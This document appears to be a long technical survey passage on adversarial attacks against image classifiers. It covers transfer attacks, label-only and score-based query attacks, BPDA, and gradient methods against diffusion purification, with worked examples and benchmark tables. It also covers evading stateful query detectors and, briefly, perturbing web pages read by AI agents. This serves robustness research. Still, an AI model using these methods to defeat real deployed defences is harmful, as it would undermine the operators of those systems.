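Attacking several substitutes at once has a similar purpose, since a direction that fools all of them is more likely to fool the target too. The substitutes can all come from one network. A method called LGV trains a substitute for a few more passes through the data at a high learning rate, saves its weights 40 times during this training, and attacks the saved versions together. Its success rate on the same target was 90.11%.

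### Why targeted attacks transfer less well

An untargeted attack only has to make the model rank some other class above the true one. A targeted attack has to make one chosen class rank first, so the direction in input space that leads toward that class must also be similar in the two models.

Suppose the target's raw scores for a picture of a cat are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich". A perturbation that makes the substitute classify the picture as "ostrich" lowers the target's cat score by 3, raises its ostrich score by 3 and doesn't change the dog score. The scores are now 2, 4 and 3, so the target classifies the picture as "dog". The perturbation succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one, even though it moved both the cat and ostrich scores in the right direction.

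As the perturbation budget grew, MetaMind's network labelled most of the altered digits 4 or 8, whatever they had been. At ε = 0.25, it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s. This suggests that the target model can strongly influence which error occurs. An attacker who wanted those 3s classified as 5s would have had to overcome the network's tendency to label them 8 without seeing that tendency.

### Transfer against robust models

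Most of the high success rates above come from attacks on undefended targets. In the first version of their study, from December 2024, Djilani and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Every attack, including two that also query the target, had a success rate below 4% on the adversarially trained network.

A later version of the study adds more attacks and larger budgets. At 16/255, the best pure transfer attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded on 15.61% of images, while the same attack succeeded on 83.53% for the ordinary network. The attack smooths the substitute's gradient so that it depends less on the exact position of each feature. Running it for five times as many steps raised its success rate on the adversarially trained network only to 18.69%.

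The benchmark from Wang and colleagues appears to contradict this, because it gives the momentum attack a success rate of 40.6% on an adversarially trained target at 16/255, while Djilani and colleagues found 10.52% for the same method and budget. Much of the difference probably arises because the benchmark also counts images that the target gets wrong without any attack, and adversarially trained ImageNet models get many wrong. The benchmark's rates for that target are also nearly the same for FGSM (40.0%), the plain iterative attack (39.7%) and the momentum attack, which would be odd if the attacks were causing most of the errors.

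The substitutes in these tests had ordinary training. Djilani and colleagues then compared two substitutes with the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2 (a wide version of a ResNet), one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. For each substitute, the table gives the highest success rate among nine transfer attacks at 4/255. The AutoAttack column is the benchmark for white-box strength, since three of AutoAttack's four attacks use the target's gradients. ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network and Swin-L a large vision transformer, both adversarially trained. The combined model joins an adversarially trained network to an ordinary one.

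| Robust target | AutoAttack | Best transfer, ordinary substitute | Best transfer, robust substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 2.17% | 14.40% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 1.19% | 9.74% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L | 25.48% | 2.79% | 7.59% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 1.22% | 8.95% |

With the ordinary substitute, the best transfer attack reached between 4% and 11% of AutoAttack's success rate. The robust substitute raised that to between 28% and 38%. Both ranges overstate how well transfer attacks would do in practice, because an attacker who cannot test the nine attacks on the target would not know which to choose.

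Gradient alignment explains at least part of the improvement. Over 1,000 images, Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust substitutes than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. The results of two attacks on Swin-L are also consistent with this explanation. LGV's extra training reduced the robust substitute's robust accuracy to 0%, and LGV's success rate rose only from 1.10% to 1.57%. The momentum attack did not alter the robust substitute, and its success rate rose from 0.51% to 8.94%.

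Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the robust substitute was much worse, with the momentum attack's success rate falling from 51.62% to 15.96%. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found instead that examples from adversarially trained substitutes transferred better. They made examples at 16/255 on four small architectures, each with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tested them on eight larger architectures. Ordinary targets averaged 32.88% accuracy on examples from ordinary substitutes and 26.58% on examples from adversarially trained ones. For adversarially trained targets, the figures were 48.09% and 13.16%.

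Both studies therefore favour a robust substitute against a robust target, and they disagree only about ordinary targets. Their different budgets may explain the disagreement. Demontis and colleagues found that examples made on smoother, strongly regularised models needed larger perturbations, and adversarial training also tends to smooth a model. A perturbation of 4/255 may therefore be too small for an example made on a robust substitute to be effective, while 16/255 may be large enough. But the studies also used different attacks and different kinds of adversarial training, and neither tested robust substitutes against ordinary targets at both budgets.

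### When a transfer attack fails

A successful transfer attack gives the attacker an image within the budget that the target misclassifies. If the attack fails, the target may have no adversarial example near the original image, or the substitute may have been a poor match for the target.

The results for Swin-L show how large the second effect can be. One of the nine attacks, which randomly varies the substitute's shortcut connections, fooled Swin-L on 0.53% of images with the ordinary substitute and 8.16% with the robust one. The target, the budget and the substitute's architecture were the same in both runs. AutoAttack fooled Swin-L on 25.98% of images, so with either substitute the transfer attack missed most of the vulnerable images.

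A poor match can also rank defences in the wrong order. With the ordinary substitute, the combined model looks like the weakest of the four in the table, although AutoAttack fools one of the others, ResNet-18, about twice as often. With the robust substitute, the combined model looks like the strongest. The first result is probably due to the combined model's ordinary component, which resembles the ordinary substitute. The same uncertainty applies to targets with an unusual design, such as the retina-inspired networks discussed later, which researchers attacked with a ResNet substitute.

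Someone with the target's weights can check for a mismatch between the substitute and the target by measuring gradient alignment, the cosine between the two models' gradients. An outside attacker cannot do this. A high value means that the substitute was a reasonable choice. A low value is ambiguous, because masking in the target can also make its gradient point in an uninformative direction, which lowers the cosine even for a substitute whose examples transfer well.

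## The boundary attack and other attacks that only query the model

An attacker who can query the target model does not need a substitute model, so the attack does not depend on how well a substitute matches the target. The number of queries needed depends largely on whether the target returns class scores or only a label.

### The boundary attack step by step

The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from a misclassified image, which may look nothing like the original, and moves towards the original. PGD goes in the opposite direction, starting at or near the original and moving away from it until the label changes.

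For an untargeted attack, the starting image is noise. The attacker draws every pixel value at random, and draws again if the model happens to give the noise the original's label. For a targeted attack, the starting image is any picture that the model assigns to the target class. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Add a small random change to the current image, then adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. This is a sideways step, along a sphere centred on the original.
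2. Query the model. If the label is no longer wrong (or, in a targeted attack, no longer the target class), discard the change and draw another.
3. Move the image a small fraction of the remaining distance straight towards the original.
4. Query again, and keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.

Suppose the current image is 10 units from the original, the sideways step is 10% of that distance and the inward step is 1%. The sideways step moves the image by 1 unit but leaves it 10 units away, and the inward step brings it to 9.9. If every attempt succeeded, about 690 rounds would reduce the distance by a factor of 1,000. In practice the attack takes far longer, because many attempts fail and the steps shrink.

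The attack adjusts both step sizes. If the boundary is flat over the length of a sideways step, a random direction is equally likely to lead to either side of it, so about half the sideways steps should succeed. If far fewer succeed, the boundary curves within the step, and the attack shortens the step. If about half or more succeed, the attack can lengthen it. The attack also shortens the inward step when too few inward moves succeed and lengthens it when too many do. At the point on a flat boundary nearest the original, the sphere around the original only touches the boundary, so every sideways step lands on the correctly classified side. Inward moves fail there too, so the inward step shrinks towards zero and the attack ends.

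The boundary attack needs no derivatives or class scores. It draws random directions and uses the model's label to choose which ones to keep. It therefore works on models with layers that backpropagation cannot handle, and with any yes-or-no definition of success, such as pushing the true class out of the top five. It also found small perturbations on networks protected by defensive distillation, which a later section covers.

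### Results against gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with FGSM and two stronger gradient attacks that also look for the smallest perturbation. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary of that linear model, and repeats. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes many gradient steps to reduce the perturbation's size and a margin loss together.

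The score for each image is the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation divided by the number of pixel values. The table gives the median over 1,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and over 250 images for the three ImageNet networks. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
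| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The boundary attack beat Carlini–Wagner on every network except the MNIST one. DeepFool beat the boundary attack on all three ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack was narrowly the best of the four attacks.

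Squaring the scores makes the gaps between attacks look larger than they are. On ResNet-50, the square roots give typical changes of 0.07 intensity levels per value for DeepFool, 0.08 for the boundary attack and 0.12 for Carlini–Wagner. Saving the image in whole intensity levels would erase such a change if it were spread evenly. The comparison therefore mainly tests how precisely each attack locates the nearest boundary.

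Brendel and colleagues also did not test the best that exact gradients can do. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with its default settings, and DeepFool, a simpler method that needs much less computation, beat it on four of the five networks. Better settings might have closed the gap.

In the targeted comparison, Carlini–Wagner found smaller perturbations than the boundary attack on all three networks tested. It scored 4.8 × 10⁻³ against the boundary attack's 6.5 × 10⁻³ on MNIST, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ against 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, and 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ against 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ on VGG-19. The boundary attack's perturbations were about 16%, 5% and 32% larger in length, respectively.

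### The cost of using only labels

The attacks that nearly tied on ResNet-50 needed very different numbers of passes through the network. Brendel and colleagues counted each attack's forward passes, which give a prediction, and backward passes, which give a gradient, and averaged the counts over 20 images.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
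| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary | 1,200,000 | 0 |

If forward and backward passes count equally, the boundary attack needed about 38 times as many passes as Carlini–Wagner and 27,000 times as many as DeepFool. With enough queries, a label-only attack can match the result of an exact-gradient attack. On these undefended networks, the gradient's main advantage was speed, because one backward pass gives the slope for every pixel value, while each query of the boundary attack gives a single yes or no.

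The time an attack takes can decide whether it is feasible for an outside attacker. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) note in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, an attack that needs 1.2 million queries for one image would take about 11 hours.

The attack needs far fewer queries if the attacker only wants a change that people cannot see. In one targeted example, it started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only a cat, while the model still classified the picture as a Dalmatian. But an attack that stops after 1,000 steps, as in the 2020 comparison described in a later section, is usually still far from its final result.

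Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognizes brand logos and one that recognizes celebrities. For some images the score was around 10⁻⁷, as on ResNet-50. For most it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or changes of roughly 8 to 25 intensity levels per value. Nobody outside the company could run a gradient attack on these models, so it is unclear whether they were more robust or the boundary attack was further from the best solution.

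### Estimating the gradient from class scores

If the target returns class scores, the attacker can calculate the loss and estimate its gradient. The simplest way is by finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h and measures how much the loss changes:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)] / h,

where eᵢ is 1 for pixel value i and 0 for all the others. This takes one query per pixel value, plus one for the unaltered image. Inception v3 has 268,203 inputs, so Ilyas and colleagues put the cost of one gradient at 268,204 queries. Ten steps of PGD would take about 2.7 million, more than twice what the boundary attack used on ResNet-50. The first attack of this kind, ZOO (short for zeroth-order optimisation), used several shortcuts to reduce the cost.

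Two later methods change all the pixels at once. Natural evolution strategies (NES) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) both draw a random direction v, query the model a short way along it in each direction, and calculate

[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h ≈ v·g.

They multiply v by this number and average the results over many directions. NES usually draws the entries of v from a normal distribution, while SPSA sets each one to +1 or −1.

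The three-pixel gradient from earlier is g = (3, −1, 2), which the attacker cannot see. The direction (1, 1, 1) gives v·g = 4 and contributes (4, 4, 4). The direction (1, −1, 1) gives 6 and contributes (6, −6, 6). The average is (5, −1, 5), which has an alignment of 0.97 with g after four queries. A less lucky draw, (1, 1, −1), gives 0 and contributes nothing.

Real images are much harder because they have many dimensions. With k random directions and d pixel values, the best possible estimate typically has an alignment of about √(k/d). For Inception v3 and 100 directions, that is about 0.019, ten times better than a single random direction but still very low. The attack can still work because, over many steps, the random errors in the estimates largely cancel, while the correct part adds up as long as the true gradient changes direction slowly.

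Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They then improved on it by using two facts about gradients that an attacker can know in advance. Successive gradients resemble each other, so the attack can carry its last estimate forward. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attack can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels. They called this method a bandit attack, after bandit problems, in which a player learns only from the outcomes of the moves they try. The table gives their 2018 results on Inception v3, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

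| Attack | Average queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ∞ | Average queries, ℓ2 | Failures, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandit, earlier gradients only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandit, earlier gradients and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

The averages count only successful attacks, which understates the improvement, because an attack that also succeeds on difficult images uses more queries on average. On the images that NES could solve, the full bandit attack averaged 703 queries for ℓ∞ and 999 for ℓ2.

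More queries per step make the estimates more accurate. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked a ResNet-50 that classified 75% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. They used a budget of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. With 256 estimates per step, SPSA reduced the model's accuracy to 29% and NES reduced it to 30%. A version of ZOO, which changes pixels one at a time, reduced it only to 72% without its shortcuts for ImageNet. With 8,192 estimates per step, accuracy fell to 0% under both SPSA and NES, and to 10% under this version of ZOO.

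With the larger number of estimates, SPSA also came close to PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD.

### HopSkipJump

The boundary attack discards every proposal that restores the correct label. HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced, learns from those failures too. Each iteration has three parts:

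1. A binary search along the line from the current image to the original finds the decision boundary. Each query halves the interval that contains it.
2. The attack tries many small random changes u at the boundary, and averages φ·u over them, where φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the changed image and −1 if it does not. The average points roughly away from the correctly classified region.
3. The attack moves in that direction. It first tries a long step and halves it until the model misclassifies the result.

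Suppose the margin by which the model errs has the gradient (3, −1, 2) at a point on the boundary. Moving from that point along (1, 1, 1) or (1, −1, 1) increases the margin and makes the label wrong, so the attack adds both directions to its gradient estimate. Moving along (−1, 1, 1) reduces the margin and restores the correct label, so the attack reverses this direction and adds (1, −1, −1). The first two directions sum to (2, 0, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the gradient. Adding the reversed direction gives (3, −1, 1) and raises the similarity to 0.97.

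Labels lose surprisingly little information at the boundary itself. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate the average squared alignment of an estimate that uses only the signs of the slopes along q perpendicular random directions:

(1/d) · [(2/π)(q − 1) + 1].

If the attacker knew the full slopes, the squared alignment would be q/d. For large q, knowing only their signs gives 2/π of that squared alignment, or about 80% of the alignment itself. Many of the extra queries in a label-only attack are used to find the boundary and return to it after every step.

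Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the boundary attack at equal numbers of queries. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original image for untargeted attacks on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, boundary | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
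| ImageNet, boundary | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

The boundary attack made little progress in its first 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, its median distance after 5,000 queries was still more than four times the usual limit of 0.5, whereas HopSkipJump's was well below the limit. An evaluation that allowed 5,000 queries would make the network look robust to the boundary attack but fragile to HopSkipJump, even though both are label-only attacks.

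Even 20,000 queries are few for ImageNet. Brendel and colleagues report a score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50, which corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.12 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. At 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance was about seven times as large, and the boundary attack's was about 22 times as large. Targeted attacks were slower still, with medians of 10.95 for HopSkipJump and 40.92 for the boundary attack.

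### The Square Attack

Score-based attacks do not have to estimate a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced the Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. Its ℓ∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe up or down by the full budget ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel within it to the original plus or minus ε, and queries the model. The attack keeps the square if it shrinks the true class's lead over the other classes. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, from about 50 pixels across to 3 for an ImageNet photograph with a limit of 10,000 queries.

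The shape of the changes matters because convolutional networks process small square patches of the image. Among regions with the same number of pixels, a square contains the most complete patches, so it can strongly affect more of the first layer's outputs. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the attack needed 73 queries on average, while a version that changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, needed 401.

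Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with earlier score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the same perturbation budget and a limit of 10,000 queries. One of the earlier attacks, SignHunter, estimates the signs of the gradient for groups of pixels.

| Average queries (failures) | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
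| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the initial stripes fooled the network on at least half the images. A budget of 0.05 is large for an undefended network, and such low counts are little evidence of how the attack performs on robust ones. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack because it does not use gradients and so complements attacks that do.

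### Recent label-only attacks

Trying only +ε and −ε also works without scores. RayS, a label-only attack from 2020, represents a direction as a list of plus and minus signs, one per pixel value. It flips the signs in one block, measures how far the image must move in the new direction before the label changes, and keeps the flip if the distance is shorter than before. The blocks become smaller as the search continues. A binary search measures each distance to within 0.001 in about ten queries.

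*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of that search. The attack compares two candidate flips by moving the image the same distance in both directions. If only one image fools the model, that direction is better, and the attack doesn't need the exact boundary distances. If both or neither fool the model, the attack tries another distance. At the median of the likely boundary distances, each candidate has an even chance of fooling the model, so the test separates them half the time and a comparison takes two attempts, or four queries, on average. In the experiments, the median version needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison.

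The table gives results on ImageNet at ε = 0.05 with a limit of 10,000 queries. Averages again cover only successful attacks.

| Average queries (success rate) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 589 (29.5%) | 1,220 (12.7%) | 997 (18.8%) |
| RayS | 470 (100%) | 1,244 (98.8%) | 1,005 (98.8%) |
| ADBA, median version | 198 (100%) | 686 (99.3%) | 652 (99.8%) |

HopSkipJump's success rates here are suspiciously low. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, its ℓ∞ version reached a median distance of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so it should have succeeded on well over half the images at 0.05. Different settings or network weights may explain the discrepancy. The comparison between ADBA and RayS is more informative because they search in nearly the same way.

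At the same budget, the Square Attack needed 73 queries on ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception v3, while ADBA needed 686 and 418. Hiding the scores slows an attack but does not prevent it. These results suggest that an attacker without scores needs two to ten times as many queries, though the ratios are rough because the two experiments used different trained weights.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, explain why searching over signs works. They prove that attacks like RayS gradually approach the sign of the exact gradient, the direction that FGSM uses. Guessing complete sign patterns at random would be impractical. By their bound, an even chance of an alignment of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image would take about 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses, and although the bound is loose, a normal approximation still gives around 50 million. Flipping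 blocks of signs is faster because neighbouring gradient entries often share a sign. Their own attack is designed to work with fewer than 100 queries. It chooses its first direction from the image's frequency content, without querying the model, and then keeps coherent regions together when it flips signs.

Targeted attacks still need many queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives a usual range of 10,000 to 50,000 when the target returns only labels. A substitute model can reduce this number. With perturbations limited to 16/255 on ResNet-50, starting from a perturbation made on another model cut one label-only attack's average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half the images needed no more than 12 queries, so the transferred perturbation left little to search for on those images, and a minority of difficult images must account for most of the average. Xu and colleagues instead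 use substitute models throughout the attack, adding the models' gradients to the random directions that the attack tests.

An attacker who trains a substitute on the target's labels makes the training queries once and can then attack any number of images, while most of the attacks above start over with each image. Ilyas and colleagues therefore regard substitutes as less efficient for a few images but increasingly competitive as the number grows.

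An attack that makes fewer queries is also harder to detect. Some services could record recent queries and flag nearly identical images. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, in tests that included the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and the Square Attack. After so few queries, the boundary attack has barely changed its starting image. But Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, an earlier detector of this type, caught none of their attacks.

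## Backward pass differentiable approximation

The boundary attack uses no gradients, so a layer that blocks backpropagation does not stop it. An attacker who has the weights can instead replace that layer's derivative and keep the exact derivatives of all the others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and named it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

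Suppose the layer computes a function h with no useful derivative. The attacker chooses a smooth function g whose output is close to that of h, and computes each gradient in two passes:

1. On the forward pass, run the whole model as it is, including h, and calculate the loss.
2. On the backward pass, apply the chain rule as usual, but use the derivative of g wherever the derivative of h would appear.

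The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD. Each gradient is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps. BPDA can also help with a differentiable layer whose derivative is of little use to the attack.

### The identity as a stand-in

Many defences transform the image before an ordinary classifier f receives it, so the model as a whole computes f(h(x)). If the transformation changes the image only a little, h(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can use the identity function, g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. The approximate gradient is then

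∇ₓ f(h(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = h(x).

In practice, the attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the untransformed one. Researchers who train networks with non-differentiable parts call this the straight-through estimator. Athalye and colleagues cite a 2013 paper on it by Bengio, Léonard and Courville.

The real layer has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend (described below) and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding (covered in a later section). Using the identity in both passes removes the transformation from the calculation, so the attacker is attacking f alone and hoping that the result also fools f(h(x)), which is a transfer attack. BPDA instead computes the gradient at h(x),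 the image that the classifier receives.

BPDA is a white-box attack that uses an approximate gradient. Papers often list it with black-box attacks, as the 2020 comparison on retina-inspired networks does, because none of them uses the exact gradient. If BPDA beats PGD, the approximation was more useful for the attack than the gradient PGD used. The result doesn't measure what an attacker without access to the model's internals could do.

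### A rounding layer

Suppose a layer rounds a pixel to the nearest 0.25, and the classifier mislabels the image once the rounded value reaches 0.5. The pixel starts at 0.36, which rounds to 0.25. The loss rises by 3 per unit of the rounded value.

A tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative of the rounding is 0 and the exact gradient is 3 × 0 = 0. PGD therefore leaves the pixel at 0.36. If the identity replaces the rounding on the backward pass, the gradient is 3 × 1 = 3, so the attack brightens the pixel. The first step of 0.01 takes it to 0.37, which still rounds to 0.25. The second takes it to 0.38, past the midpoint at 0.375, so the rounded value jumps to 0.5 and the label flips after a total change of 0.02.

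A score-based attack that tests changes of 0.01 in each direction would fail here too, because 0.35 and 0.37 both round to 0.25. An attacker who left the rounding out of both passes would expect the label to flip only at 0.5 and so overestimate the necessary change by a factor of seven.

Rounding has a slope of 0 at almost every point, but the rounded value rises by 0.25 for every 0.25 that the pixel rises, so the identity's slope of 1 is correct on average over longer distances.

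### An image shifted by one pixel

Now suppose the layer moves every pixel one place to the right and wraps the last pixel round to the front. If the image is (x₁, x₂, x₃), the classifier receives (x₃, x₁, x₂). Suppose also that the loss depends only on the classifier's second input, and that its gradient with respect to the classifier's three inputs is (0, 3, 0).

The classifier's second input is x₁, so the exact gradient with respect to the image is (3, 0, 0), and increasing x₁ by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.03. The identity approximation ignores the shift and assigns the slope to x₂. Changing x₂ affects only the classifier's third input, which doesn't affect the loss, so the first-order gain is zero.

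The approximation can even produce a step that lowers the loss. If the classifier's gradient is (−2, 3, 0) and the exact gradient for the image is (3, 0, −2), an ℓ∞ step of 0.01 using the exact gradient raises the loss by 0.05. The identity approximation gives (−2, 3, 0) instead, so the attack darkens x₁ and brightens x₂, which lowers the loss by 0.03.

A one-pixel shift in a photograph is barely noticeable, so it seems to satisfy h(x) ≈ x at least as well as coarse rounding does. It matters more that the stand-in responds to a perturbation in roughly the same way as the real layer. On a photograph, a one-pixel shift would probably remove only part of the attacker's gain, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. BPDA would also be unnecessary for a shift, since backpropagation handles it exactly.

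### Input transformations and PixelDefend

In 2018, Guo and colleagues tested five transformations as defences for ImageNet classifiers. They cropped and rescaled images, reduced the number of intensity levels, compressed images as JPEGs, dropped random pixels and filled them in smoothly, or rebuilt each image from small patches of clean images. The best defences kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack the team tried.

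Athalye and colleagues reproduced those results on Inception v3 and then attacked each transformation with a method suited to it. Reducing the intensity levels is the rounding layer from the example above. The identity gradient was enough to defeat both this defence and JPEG compression. Cropping is differentiable but random, so they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. They combined EOT with BPDA for the last two transformations, which are random and non-differentiable. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every targeted attack made the classifier predict the chosen class.

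The perturbation budget in that experiment is uncertain. The text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05, or about 13 intensity levels, but the summary table gives 0.005. The smaller value fits better with another description of the same budget, which gives it as 0.01 when normalised by the size of the image's pixel values.

BPDA still works against JPEG compression in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on 60 web-shop pages that AI agents read as images. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA. The 8.3% figure is based on the worst of three perturbations for each page, so BPDA may not account for the whole drop.

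PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that estimates how probable an image is. Before classification, it searches near the input for a more probable image, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable. Its creators claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They dismissed an attack through the whole defence because it would take too much computation and be prone to vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by using BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 9%. They used a newer version of the generative model because a trained copy was available, so the two figures don't describe exactly the same defence. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

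BPDA did less well against Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with a similar one from a generative network. The attack succeeded on 45% of images.

### Gradients for diffusion purification

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) cleans images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic images by removing noise a little at a time. It adds enough random noise to swamp a small perturbation, removes the noise in about 100 steps for a CIFAR-10 image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

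Every step has a derivative, so the exact gradient exists, but it is expensive and unstable. Ordinary backpropagation stores the internal values of every step and soon fills a GPU's memory. Each purification also draws new noise, so the same image can produce a different gradient, and sometimes a different label, each time. Attackers usually handle the noise with EOT, and they have computed the gradient in four ways:

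- **Identity.** The attacker skips the purifier on the backward pass, as in the simplest form of BPDA. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains this choice by the time and memory that the exact gradient needs.
- **Adjoint.** The attacker treats purification as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards to recover the gradient. This saves memory, but errors in the numerical solution make the gradient approximate.
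- **Surrogate.** The attacker removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, such as 10 instead of 100, and backpropagates through that shorter process. The finished image is then tested on the full defence.
- **Exact.** The attacker stores only the image between steps and recomputes the internal values of each step when the backward pass reaches it. This technique, called checkpointing, takes more time but far less memory.

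The identity function is a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that the average ℓ2 distance between CIFAR-10 adversarial images and the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. With the noise held fixed, the purifier shrank differences between nearby images to about a quarter of their size. It shrank them unevenly, and mostly preserved differences that resemble natural variation between images.

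BPDA can choose a poor attack direction when the purifier shrinks changes in some directions more than in others. Suppose the purifier keeps 90% of a change in one direction and 5% of a change in another, and the classifier's gradient along these directions is (1, 3). The exact gradient through the purifier is (0.9, 0.15), but BPDA uses (1, 3) and puts most of its perturbation in the direction that the purifier mostly removes. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.47, so under an ℓ2 budget BPDA achieves less than half the first-order gain of the exact gradient.

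### How DiffPure's reported robustness fell

The original evaluation of DiffPure used AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared adjoint gradients with those from the identity and the surrogate. Its main experiments ran 200 steps of PGD on 512 CIFAR-10 images and averaged each gradient over 20 draws of noise.

Later studies computed the exact gradient with checkpointing. The first in the table below is *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then corrected errors in earlier checkpointing code. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) compared exact gradients with BPDA under the same conditions, using 510 images, 100 steps and 20 draws per gradient.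 All the results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Identity (BPDA) | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Exact, earlier code | 62.11% |
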